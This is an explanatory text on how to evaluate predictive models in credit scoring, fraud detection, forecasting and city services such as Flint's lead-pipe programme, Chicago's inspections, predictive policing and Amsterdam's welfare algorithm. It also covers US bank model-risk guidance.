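All of these tests use loans that the lender made, so they leave out the applicants it rejected. This is the selective labels problem. Lenders try to estimate whether those applicants would have repaid, using one of several methods of *reject inference*.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have similar scores. The lender approved 600 of them, and 30 (5%) defaulted. The simplest method counts each approved loan 1.67 times, so that the 600 borrowers represent all 1,000 applicants. This assumes that the 400 refused applicants would also have defaulted at a rate of 5%. Another method, *parcelling*, assumes that the refused applicants are riskier by a factor that the developers choose. With a factor of 2, the developers label 40 of the 400 as defaulters, and the overall rate becomes 7%.

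The lender in the earlier examples breaks even at a default risk of 10%, so it would have made money by approving the 400 if the true value of that factor is below 2, and lost money if it is above 2. The lender can't tell which is true from the 600 approved loans. Developers can't find out by testing the model on the labels they invented either, because they would only be measuring how well it agrees with their own guess.

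Credit bureau records help a little in judging how refused applicants would have repaid, because some of them borrowed elsewhere and the lender can see whether they repaid. But those who found another lender are probably better risks than those who didn't, and they borrowed on different terms. Crook and Banasik (2004), in *Does reject inference really improve the performance of application scoring models?*, used data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone, so they could check guesses about normally refused applicants against real outcomes. The common methods they tried brought little or no improvement to the scoring models. To learn more, a lender has to approve some applicants it would normally refuse.

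### Watching for change before the defaults arrive

With a 24-month window, the lender will wait two years for a full back-test of its first new loans. In the meantime it can check whether the people applying still resemble those in the original sample. The usual measure is the *population stability index*, or PSI:

$$PSI=\sum_i (c_i-o_i)\ln\frac{c_i}{o_i}$$

where $o_i$ is the share of the original sample in score band $i$ and $c_i$ is the share of current applicants in the same band.

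| Score band | Original share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Third | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.127 |

By convention, lenders treat a PSI below 0.10 as stable, a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a major shift. The 0.13 falls in the middle range. Nobody derived these cut-offs from the losses from wrong decisions, and they ignore sample size. With ten bands and only 100 applicants a month, the index averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed, and it passes 0.10 by chance in roughly a third of months.

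The index also doesn't show the direction of a shift. The applicants in the table moved towards higher scores, but the same movement in reverse would also give 0.13. To find out what the shift means, the lender has to combine it with default rates. Suppose the four bands had default rates of 12%, 6%, 3% and 1%. The original mix of applicants implies an overall default rate of 5.3%, and the current mix implies 4.05%. If the actual rate stays at 5.3%, a manager who watches only the total will see no change, although borrowers are defaulting about 30% more often than their scores predict.

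The same problem can exist even when the PSI is zero, because people with a given score may be riskier than before. Lenders therefore also track early signs such as the share of new borrowers who are 30 days late after three months.

### What US regulators expect of banks

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued new guidance on model risk, SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which had set the standard for bank models since 2011.

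The regulators divide validation into three parts. Validators review a model's *conceptual soundness* by examining design choices, such as using a 24-month window and dropping indeterminate borrowers. For complex models, they may compare results with those of another model instead of working through the theory. *Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened, as in the back-test above. In *ongoing monitoring*, the bank checks whether changes in its products, clients or markets have made the model worse. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it before then if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

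The regulators also want *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get things changed. If a junior analyst notices that the developers dropped the indeterminate borrowers and understands why it matters, but can't make them rerun the test, the bank doesn't have effective challenge.

A bank that buys its model from a vendor may never see the code or the training data. The regulators still advise it to learn how the vendor designed and tested the model, and to keep checking the model's accuracy itself. The bank can check accuracy without the code or training data by back-testing the scores it received against its own loan records.

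How much of this work a model needs depends on its *materiality*, meaning how much business depends on it and for what purpose. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. They will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

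The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and fit examinations to each bank's risks. This argument is partly convincing, because a small bank with one simple scorecard may benefit little from the documentation that a large trading bank needs and could spend the money on a better back-test.

However, the regulators also removed detail that protected validators. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the 2011 version dealt at length with separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. The new version puts the rigour of a review above the bank's organisational structure. Structure alone doesn't make a review rigorous, but a validator whose bonus depends on the head of lending has a reason not to look hard for errors. The OCC's *Model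 Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

### The models that the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can apply the guidance directly if it scores loans with logistic regression, but it has to work out its own controls if it uses a language model to rate the same applications.

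The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules suited language models poorly and were slowing careful use of them. But it criticizes regulators for removing the framework without replacing it, since examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge these systems. It adds that AI agents often pass their output to other agents, so one error can spread through a whole process. Harker (2026) is more optimistic, and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use.

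In June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks during routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, according to unnamed sources cited in Channel NewsAsia's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

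The OCC went further on 4 November with a framework for examiners on "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and SR 26-2 still covers the rest.

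The OCC sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system does alone, and gives less weight to how sophisticated the technology is. Its examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The OCC also recognises that ordinary validation may not be enough. A bank could test a language model in March and have a different one in June because the vendor updated it, a problem that Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights. The OCC wants banks to consider contract terms such as advance notice of these updates, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*.

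This answers part of the criticism, since examiners at one agency now have a list of things to look for. But the OCC states that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the framework sets no minimum test that a language model must pass before it scores borrowers. The agencies also want to loosen their guidance on vendors. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies found banks were reading the 2023 version as more prescriptive than intended.

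### Does machine learning beat the scorecard?

A slightly better ranking of applicants by risk can be worth a lot of money to a large lender. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 5% would default, and the lender approves the safest 80%. If scores follow bell curves, raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.72 cuts defaults among approved borrowers from about 2,790 to 2,640. For the lender in the earlier examples, each of these 150 avoided defaults saves £5,400, and lending to someone who repays instead earns £600, so the better model is worth about £900,000.

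Older comparisons suggest that such gains are possible. In *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*, Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) tested 41 methods on eight sets of loan data and found that several, including random forests, predicted better than logistic regression. Results on later loans are less clear. In the 2025 digital lending study described earlier, the random forest's advantage disappeared on loans made after the training period.

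Part of the reason may be how researchers choose their test cases. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) assembled eight industry datasets, including loan applications, and tested many methods on later records instead of randomly chosen ones, which changed how the methods ranked. Boosted decision trees and fairly simple neural networks did best, while more elaborate neural networks lost much of the advantage they had shown in other benchmarks.

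The 2026 results don't establish whether a scorecard or boosted trees would work better for an ordinary lender, because the real borrowers in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* defaulted about ten times as often as a personal-loan lender might expect. A lender choosing between them should compare both on its own most recent completed loans. If the difference could be due to chance, the lender should probably keep the scorecard, which is easier to explain and monitor.

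Better prediction doesn't benefit all borrowers equally. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. A more flexible model distinguishes more finely between borrowers, which lowers the predicted risk for some and raises it for others.

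### People with thin credit files

A person who has rarely borrowed has a *thin file*, with few records to predict from. Suppose that in each of two groups of applicants, half have a 4% chance of default and half have a 20% chance. The first group has long credit histories, so the model can tell the halves apart, and a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10% approves the safer half. The second group has thin files, so the model predicts the average risk, 12%, for everyone in it, and the lender refuses them all.

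The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so a calibration test would not detect the problem. Measuring the AUC within each group would reveal it, because the AUC is 0.5 among people with thin files. Noisy scores don't always lead to refusals. If the average risk among people with thin files had been 8%, the lender would have approved all of them, including those who were likely to default.

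Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used US consumer credit scores were noisier for historically under-served groups, mainly because these groups' credit files contained less information, not because the model fitted them badly. A more complex model of the same files would therefore help little. In a simulation of the mortgage market, giving all groups equally precise scores removed about half of the gap in approval rates. That estimate depends on the simulation's assumptions about how lenders behave, and the data predate the recent growth in the use of bank-account records.

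Other information can partly make up for missing credit bureau data. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 250,000 purchases on credit from a German online shop. Website data, such as a customer's type of device and email provider, predicted default with an AUC of 0.70, slightly better than the credit bureau score's 0.68. Combining the data with the score gave an AUC of 0.74. The website data worked about as well for customers with no bureau score. However, these were small purchases on short-term credit, and a person's choice of phone may reveal income or age, so a lender would need to check the effect on each group before using such data for loans. European law also imposes specific duties for credit scoring.

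### Why most fraud alerts are false

Fraud is much rarer than default. In a data set researchers often use, of European card payments over two days in September 2013, 492 of 284,807 payments (0.17%) were fraudulent. Suppose a bank processes a million payments with the same fraud rate, and its model flags 80% of the frauds and only 0.5% of the genuine payments. The model flags 1,360 frauds and about 4,990 genuine payments, so its precision is 21%.

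Developers often train fraud models on a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, because fraud is otherwise rare in the data. If they also test it on such a sample, the same model has a precision of 99.4%. A bank that buys it because of that figure will find that nearly four in five alerts are false in actual use. The raw scores will also be far too high as probabilities until someone corrects them for the real base rate of fraud.

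Alerts can be worth following up even when precision is low. If a call to the customer costs £5 and would stop a £300 fraud, calling saves money on average when the chance of fraud is above 1.7%. In this example, the bank spends about £32,000 on calls and stops £408,000 of fraud. Some alerts may still not be worth a call, even though the calls save money overall. If the thousand lowest-scoring alerts contain only five frauds, the bank spends £5,000 on them to save £1,500. A bank with too few staff to follow up every alert should rank alerts by the probability of fraud times the amount at risk, because a 5% chance of losing £10,000 is a larger expected loss than a 50% chance of losing £40.

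These sums leave out the customers whose genuine payments the bank held up, some of whom will change banks. Releasing a fraudulent payment is also costly, since the money often can't be recovered. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses that OCC examiners are likely to look at more closely.

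After a fraud model launches, customers usually report the frauds it missed, but often only weeks later. When the bank blocks a payment and the customer never responds, nobody learns whether the payment was fraudulent. Counting every such payment as caught fraud would overstate the model's precision.

### Forecasts in the finance department

A company can test its method for forecasting cash or sales by applying it to past dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened. For example, it can forecast the thirteen weeks after the end of January 2024 using only the data it had then, and repeat the test from the end of February. It must use January's receipts as they were recorded at the time, because the accountants' later corrections would leak information the company didn't yet have. It should also report errors for one week ahead and thirteen weeks ahead separately, because averaging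 them would hide any difference in accuracy.

Simple forecasting methods are hard to beat. In the M5 competition, whose results Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos published in 2022, 5,507 teams forecast the sales of Walmart products over 28 days. Only 7.5% of them did better than the best standard method, a form of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives more weight to recent ones. The winners used boosted trees, a machine learning method, and beat it by about 22%. Newer forecasting models come already trained on large collections of other data. Those data may include past sales that were public, so the fairest test uses sales from the weeks after the model's release.

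When a company uses a forecast to decide how much cash to hold, it should consider whether a shortfall or a surplus costs more. If being a pound short costs nine times as much as holding a spare pound, the company should hold enough cash to cover its payments in nine weeks out of ten. If it held only enough for the average week, it would run short about half the time, even with an accurate forecast. Managers often adjust such forecasts by hand, so the company should save the original and test both versions.

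### Zillow's homes

In 2018 Zillow, a US property website known for its automatic home valuations, began buying homes to renovate and resell. It had to forecast each home's sale price several months ahead. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. On 2 November it announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of the company's staff. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. The home-buying division lost $881 million in 2021.

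The size of Zillow's purchases mattered because errors in forecasting the whole market don't cancel out across homes. Suppose a company buys 10,000 homes at $350,000 each. If its valuations are off by 7% in either direction for reasons particular to each home, such as a damp cellar, the errors almost cancel out in the total. But if it overestimates future prices across the whole market by 3%, it loses $105 million, and buying more homes increases the loss. Zillow also had a backlog of renovations, so it had to hold homes for longer and forecast further ahead.

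A company that buys homes can lose money even if its valuations are unbiased, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of its offers are 7% too high and half are 7% too low, and owners know what their homes are worth. They accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company overpays by 7% on every home it buys, although its average error across all the homes it valued is zero. Real owners are less well informed, and some will accept a lower price to sell quickly. But a back-test on all homes would still miss the effect, so the company has to measure its error on the offers that owners accepted.

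Zillow's published figures can't show how much of the loss came from the price forecast, the sellers' choices or the decision to buy so many homes so quickly. A better model alone might not have prevented the loss. Opendoor, Zillow's largest competitor, stayed in the business and lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, after the housing market weakened.

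## How reliable are the predictions used by cities?

Cities make predictions about things, such as whether a pipe is made of lead, and about people, such as whether someone who applies for welfare is entitled to it. A crew can check a prediction about a pipe by digging it up. Facts about people enter the city's records only if somebody reports or investigates them, so the records used to test predictions about people have gaps, which may follow a pattern. Many city predictions are harder to check than the one about the pipe but easier than the one about welfare.

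| Prediction | How the city learns the outcome | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| A water pipe contains lead | A crew digs | What lies under homes where nobody dug |
| A restaurant will fail an inspection | An inspector visits | What a stricter or more lenient inspector would have found |
| A crime will happen in a place | A victim or officer reports it | Crimes that nobody reported |
| A welfare application is unlawful | Staff investigate it | The truth about applications that staff didn't investigate |

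### Flint's lead pipes

In 2014, Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to a local river. Officials failed to treat the water properly, so it corroded the pipes and picked up lead. The city then had to replace thousands of service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main, without knowing which ones contained lead or galvanised steel. Its records consisted of old maps and over 100,000 index cards. Judging by these records, about 40% of the first homes scheduled for replacement had lead pipes, but crews found lead at 165 of the first 171 homes (96%).

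Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues built a model to help the city by estimating the probability of a hazardous pipe at each home (*ActiveRemediation*, 2018). The model used the home's age, value and location, the old records and the results of earlier digs. Boosted decision trees made the first estimate. A second statistical layer then adjusted it for location and pulled the figures for districts with few digs towards the city average.

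The early digs in Flint were poor training data because the city had picked homes it expected to have lead, mostly in three neighbourhoods. To address this selective labels problem, the researchers persuaded the city to use trucks that loosen the soil with a jet of water and suck it out, which exposes the pipe for as little as $250. They chose some of the homes for these inspections as a representative sample of the city.

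The inspections also saved money. Replacing a pipe cost about $5,000, and a crew that dug up a copper pipe wasted about $2,500. Inspecting first adds $250 if the pipe is hazardous and saves $2,250 if it is copper. With $p$ as the probability of a hazardous pipe, an inspection pays for itself when

$$(1-p)\times 2250 > p \times 250,$$

which holds for any $p$ below 0.90. Above that, the city should send the replacement crew straight away. The researchers' own rule concentrated inspections on homes with a probability near 70%, where the result would teach the model most.

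On homes held out of training, the model had an AUC of 0.94. When Abernethy and colleagues simulated their procedure on homes whose pipes were already known, 98% of replacement visits found a hazardous pipe. The actual hit rate up to September 2017 was 81.2%. Both hit rates are imperfect measures of the model in use. The simulation ignored travel time and politics, and the researchers say the model had less influence on which pipes the city replaced than on which ones it inspected.

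In 2018 an engineering firm, AECOM, took over the programme, and the city stopped using the model. The figures below come from BlueConduit, a company the researchers founded to sell such predictions.

| Year | How the city chose homes | Homes dug up | Hazardous pipes replaced | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | With the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% |
| 2018 | Without the model | 10,531 | about 1,567 | 14.9% |
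| 2019 | Homes the model rated likely | not given | not given | 64% |
| 2019 | Other homes | not given | not given | 3% |

Flint spent $19.4 million just on reburying copper pipes (Water Online, 2019). *AI Versus Lead Poisoning* reports that the model was dropped partly because residents complained that it passed them over. The mayor also wanted crews to check every line in the city. She announced this after crews had wrongly recorded some pipes as all copper because they had exposed only part of them (Michigan Public, 2019).

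A city that checks every line will have a low hit rate whatever model it uses, and by 2018 crews had already dealt with many of the homes most likely to have hazardous pipes. The fall from 70% to 15% therefore exaggerates how much the model helped. The 2019 figures are better evidence because they compare homes the model rated likely and unlikely in the same year. They also partly support the mayor. If 3% of the homes rated unlikely have hazardous pipes, a city that skips 10,000 of them leaves hazardous pipes at 300 homes.

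A court settlement in March 2019 required Flint to return to the model, according to BlueConduit. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* describes how crews' findings were then added to the model, improving its estimates for the remaining homes as they dug. In August 2026 the governor and the mayor marked the end of the replacement programme, according to the State of Michigan's *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026).

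### Lead pipes in other cities

Other cities now buy the same kind of prediction, and most of the published figures come from the seller. The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* repeats BlueConduit's report that more than 90% of its predictions of lead were correct for customers that had begun replacing pipes. In *How Artificial Intelligence Improves Efforts to Find and Replace Lead Service Lines*, the company's own data scientist explains that such a figure can mislead because a city can get a very high hit rate by digging only in neighbourhoods where good records already show lead.

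Suppose a city with 10,000 homes digs at the 1,000 that a model scores as most likely to have lead pipes, and finds lead at 920 of them, a hit rate of 92%. If only 80 of the other 9,000 homes have lead pipes, the city has found 92% of the homes with lead. If 1,080 of them do, it has found 46%, but the hit rate is still 92%.

The city can tell these situations apart by inspecting 300 of the other 9,000 homes at random. It should find about three lead pipes in the first case and about 36 in the second. At Flint's prices, the inspections would cost $75,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) lists cross-validation and a confusion matrix (a table that counts each kind of right and wrong prediction) as common ways to evaluate lead-pipe models. Both are useful, but neither can show how much lead the crews missed if they dug only where they expected to find it.

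### Chicago's restaurant inspections

Chicago has more than 15,000 food businesses and about three dozen inspectors, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. In 2015 the city began using a logistic regression to decide which restaurants to visit first. The model predicts whether an inspector will find a critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. Its inputs include past violations, the time since the last visit, the weather, nearby burglaries and which group of inspectors is involved.

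To test its restaurant inspection model, Chicago took 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 and rearranged them in the order the model would have chosen. Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015) gives the results. Inspectors had found critical violations at 258 restaurants, 141 of them (55%) in the first month. In the model's order, they would have found 178 (69%) in the first month, compared with about 129 in a random order. They would have reached the 258 restaurants an average of 7.4 days sooner by following the model.

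The test of Chicago's food inspection forecasting model was a simulation on past records, although Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* describes it as a double-blind test. The simulation assumes that an inspector who found a violation on 20 October would also have found it on 5 September. In the first independent study of the model, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) doubt this assumption because temperature violations are more common in summer.

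They also found that the strongest predictor in the model was which inspector visited. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups by how often they cited critical violations. The strictest group did so in 41% of inspections and the most lenient in 2%. In the model, switching from the most lenient group to the strictest multiplies the odds of a violation by about 17. A restaurant with a predicted risk of 5% under the most lenient group would have a predicted risk of about 48% under the strictest, with everything else unchanged.

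This can produce an apparent gain even when a model uses no information about the restaurants. Suppose 200 identical restaurants are split evenly between an inspector who cites 40% of them and one who cites 2%. If their visits are mixed, about 21 of the 42 citations come in the first half. A model that puts the strict inspector's visits first moves 40 citations there. The city also couldn't use this schedule, because the strict inspector would have two months' work in the first month and the lenient one would have none.

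Singh, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, found that the model did much the same with Chicago's data, and warned that gains which ignore such constraints "may be illusory". When different groups of inspectors visited the same restaurants, the strict ones tended to cite more violations whether they went first or second, so the difference came mainly from the inspectors. Kannan and colleagues say the model uses the inspector from the previous visit, but Singh and colleagues say it uses the one making the current visit, as the imaginary example above assumes. Either way, a restaurant's score depends heavily on who inspects it, which its owner can't control.

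The strictest inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre of the city, so the model's order would have favoured customers there. In two of the city's nine regions, inspectors following that order would have found violations at least ten days later than the city average. Singh and colleagues got fairer results by using the model to sort the list of visits for each group of inspectors. This kept part of the simulated gain and is easier to carry out, since every inspector keeps working at a normal pace.

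Inspection results after 2015 don't establish whether the model helped. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if routine inspections caught problems earlier, inspectors responding to complaints should find fewer. Instead, violation rates rose in both kinds of inspection. Restaurants may have changed, or better training may have made inspectors stricter. In July 2018 the city also adopted a new food code with different categories of violation, so the outcome the old model predicted no longer existed in the same form.

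Chicago deserves some credit for publishing its code and data, without which nobody outside the city could have found these problems. A more convincing test would have used the model's order in randomly chosen weeks and the usual order in the rest. Los Angeles did something similar with its patrols.

### Crime forecasts in Plainfield

PredPol, the company whose system Lum and Isaac simulated in Oakland, renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Each of its daily predictions specified a type of crime, a box about 500 feet square and a police shift of just under 12 hours. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared the company's predictions for Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, with crimes that the police recorded between February and December 2018.

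The journalists left out the 129 predictions for places that officers had visited, because an officer's presence might prevent a crime. Of the remaining 23,631, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime in type, place and time, a hit rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault (32 of 5,722) and 0.1% for burglary. The results barely changed when the journalists included the visited places. Plainfield's police said they had never used the software to direct patrols.

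Crime in any one place on any one shift is rare, so even a good forecast would usually be wrong. So these low rates alone don't show that the forecasts are bad. If a random box had a 0.1% chance of a matching crime, forecasts with a 0.5% hit rate would be right five times as often as random picks, but still wrong 199 times out of 200.

The Markup calls the predictions "slightly better" than throwing darts at a map but doesn't give a hit rate for random guesses. A rough estimate is possible for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 of the boxes that the journalists used to match predictions to crimes. (They made these slightly larger than Geolitica's, to be generous to the software.) The period contained about 634 shift-length intervals, which gives roughly 295,000 combinations of box and shift. With 139 reported robberies and assaults, a random guess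 would have been right about 0.05% of the time. The software's hit rate was around twelve times that.

But police officers don't patrol at random either. The Markup cites a study in Seattle in which half of all reported crime happened on 4.5% of the blocks, so a list of those blocks would have covered about eleven times as much crime as the same number of blocks chosen at random. The figures come from a different city and cover all crime, but they suggest that an officer who knew Plainfield's usual trouble spots might have done as well as the software. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also used Geolitica, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

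Unreported crimes may account for some of the apparent misses. In a national survey that The Markup cites, 41% of victims of violent crime said someone had told the police. If police heard about the same share of crimes in Geolitica's boxes, counting the unreported ones would raise the hit rate for robbery and assault from 0.6% to about 1.4%. But victims in some groups report more often than others, so the undercount may vary by area.

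The long shifts also make these predictions hard to act on. Recorded visits to the boxes lasted about 20 minutes on average. If a robbery happens in a box during the shift, an officer who stops there for 20 minutes at a random time has only about a 3% chance of being there when it starts. The visit might still deter someone for a while afterwards, which a hit rate doesn't measure.

Plainfield was the only one of 38 police departments to supply enough patrol data for the test, and results in larger cities could differ. Elgin's police chief reported that Geolitica had warned that its software might not work well where there is little crime. Geolitica didn't answer The Markup's questions, and it closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers, says it didn't buy the code for predicting crime.

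### The Los Angeles trial

A trial by the company's founders and others looks much more favourable. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, compared an algorithm with the police's own crime analysts. The algorithm borrows a method for predicting aftershocks of earthquakes. It gives each box $n$ a crime rate at time $t$ of

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

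where $\mu_n$ is the box's usual rate and the sum adds a temporary increase for every recent crime there, at times $t_i$. Suppose a box normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, with $\theta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$. A burglary then adds another 0.02 a day at first, which doubles the risk, and about half of the increase has gone after a week.

In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, an analyst and the algorithm each drew a map of boxes, usually 20 for every 12-hour shift. A random draw decided which map officers got that day. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The experiment covered 510 days of patrols across the divisions and counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

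The researchers also scored each map in one division, Southwest, on the days when officers didn't have it, so that patrols wouldn't affect the measured accuracy. The algorithm's boxes contained 46 of 986 crimes (4.7%), the analyst's contained 20 of 933 (2.1%), and random boxes would have contained about 1%. The 95% interval for the algorithm's lead is roughly 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. The algorithm also beat an analyst in two areas of Kent, England.

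These percentages aren't comparable with The Markup's. The Los Angeles figure is the share of crimes that fell inside a box (sensitivity), while the Plainfield figure is the share of boxes in which a crime happened (precision). In Los Angeles, the algorithm's 46 crimes were spread over about 4,700 boxes, so its precision was around 1%. In Plainfield, 34 of the 336 relevant crimes fell inside Geolitica's boxes, so its sensitivity was 10%. This doesn't show that it worked better than the Los Angeles version, because the types of crime and the share of the city inside the boxes were different.

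The trial has the comparison that Plainfield lacked, although the analyst in Southwest was not hard to beat. A map of the places with the most crimes in the previous seven days would have predicted 2.9% of crimes, slightly more than the analyst did. The algorithm's boxes hardly moved, with 97% of them in the same place the next day and 62% a month later. The trial didn't compare the algorithm with a plain list of the blocks with the most crime over the past year, which would have been useful.

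Better predictions don't necessarily reduce crime. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the algorithm's maps cut crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect. The 7.4% is the estimated difference in crime between average patrol levels and no patrols in the boxes on the maps. It is based on a statistical link between crime and the minutes officers spent in those boxes. The researchers randomised which maps officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes. On days with more crime, officers have more calls to answer and less time for the boxes, which would produce the same link even if the patrols did nothing.

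The estimates for the two kinds of map are also too uncertain to show whether their effects differed. An extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes on the algorithm's days and 0.47 fewer on the analysts', a difference of 0.51 with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 1.8. Total crimes were nearly equal in Foothill, another of the divisions, with 346 on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. Totals this small can't reliably reveal an effect of a few per cent, so the algorithm may have prevented some crime, but the trial doesn't establish it.

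Two of the researchers co-founded PredPol and three more were on its board of advisers, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study. A repeat study would also have to run longer, to detect a small effect and to see whether patrols start to generate records that lead to more patrols.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a system for deciding which welfare applications Amsterdam should investigate. The city wanted to catch unlawful applications without repeating the discrimination that had made earlier Dutch systems notorious. It trained the model on past applications, using 15 facts about each. The model marked a new application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked it, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register.

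The model was an "explainable boosting machine", according to The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. Such a model learns a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results, so staff can see how much each fact contributed to a score. This helps an employee question a particular flag, but it doesn't show whether the past investigations the model learned from were fair.

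As with police patrols, staff find more problems in the groups they investigate more often. According to the blog, the first version of the model was biased against migrants and men. The developers responded by reweighting, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others during training so that a group would not look riskier merely because of how staff chose cases.

The city then tried the revised model on real applications for several months from April 2023. According to the blog, the bias reversed in this pilot, and the model was now biased against Dutch nationals and women. A summary of the investigation by Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, confirms the bias against women. Reweighting can balance old records, but it can't guarantee the same balance among new applicants, who may differ from the old ones.

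Accounts of the pilot's results conflict. The journalists' article, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, says the city found that the system was still neither fair nor effective. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both accounts could be partly right if the improvement was too small to justify the risk.

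A short pilot is quite likely to give an inconclusive result. Suppose the model wrongly flags 30 of 200 women and 20 of 200 men, or 15% and 10%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 percentage points, so there might be no bias or a very large one. With 2,000 women and 2,000 men and the same rates, the interval would run from 3 to 7 points. A city could need years to collect that many cases, and it would be running a system it suspects of discrimination the whole time.

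People close to the project disagreed about whether it could be fixed. The Pulitzer Center reports that a critic saw "unfixable problems" in using the algorithm on real people, while the manager of the pilot had been proud of it and hoped it would remove bias. Amsterdam decided to scrap the algorithm. This seems reasonable given what the city knew, since a wrong flag puts an innocent person under investigation, which is worse than the wasted dig that a wrong flag causes in Flint. But if the city's figures on false positives are right, the old method led to investigations of innocent people more often than the algorithm did.

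To compare the two methods properly, Amsterdam would have had to investigate a random sample of the applications that neither method flagged. Flint could do the equivalent with a truck for $250 a home. In Amsterdam, the investigations would have burdened applicants whom nobody had any reason to suspect, and even a thorough one might miss well-hidden income.

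## Do people who review predictions make better decisions?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and 850 of them are right. Reviewers override 100, correcting 40 errors and adding 60. The organisation makes 850 + 40 − 60 = 830 right decisions, 20 fewer than if it had followed every recommendation. Overriding yes-or-no recommendations increases the number of right decisions only if more than half of the overrides are right.

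These reviewers aren't careless. They overrode 27% of the wrong recommendations (40 of 150) and only 7% of the right ones (60 of 850), so they were nearly four times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one. They still did harm because there were so many more good ones to spoil. If $a$ is the system's accuracy, $h$ the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override and $f$ the share of right ones, review increases the number of right decisions when

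$$h(1-a) > f a, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

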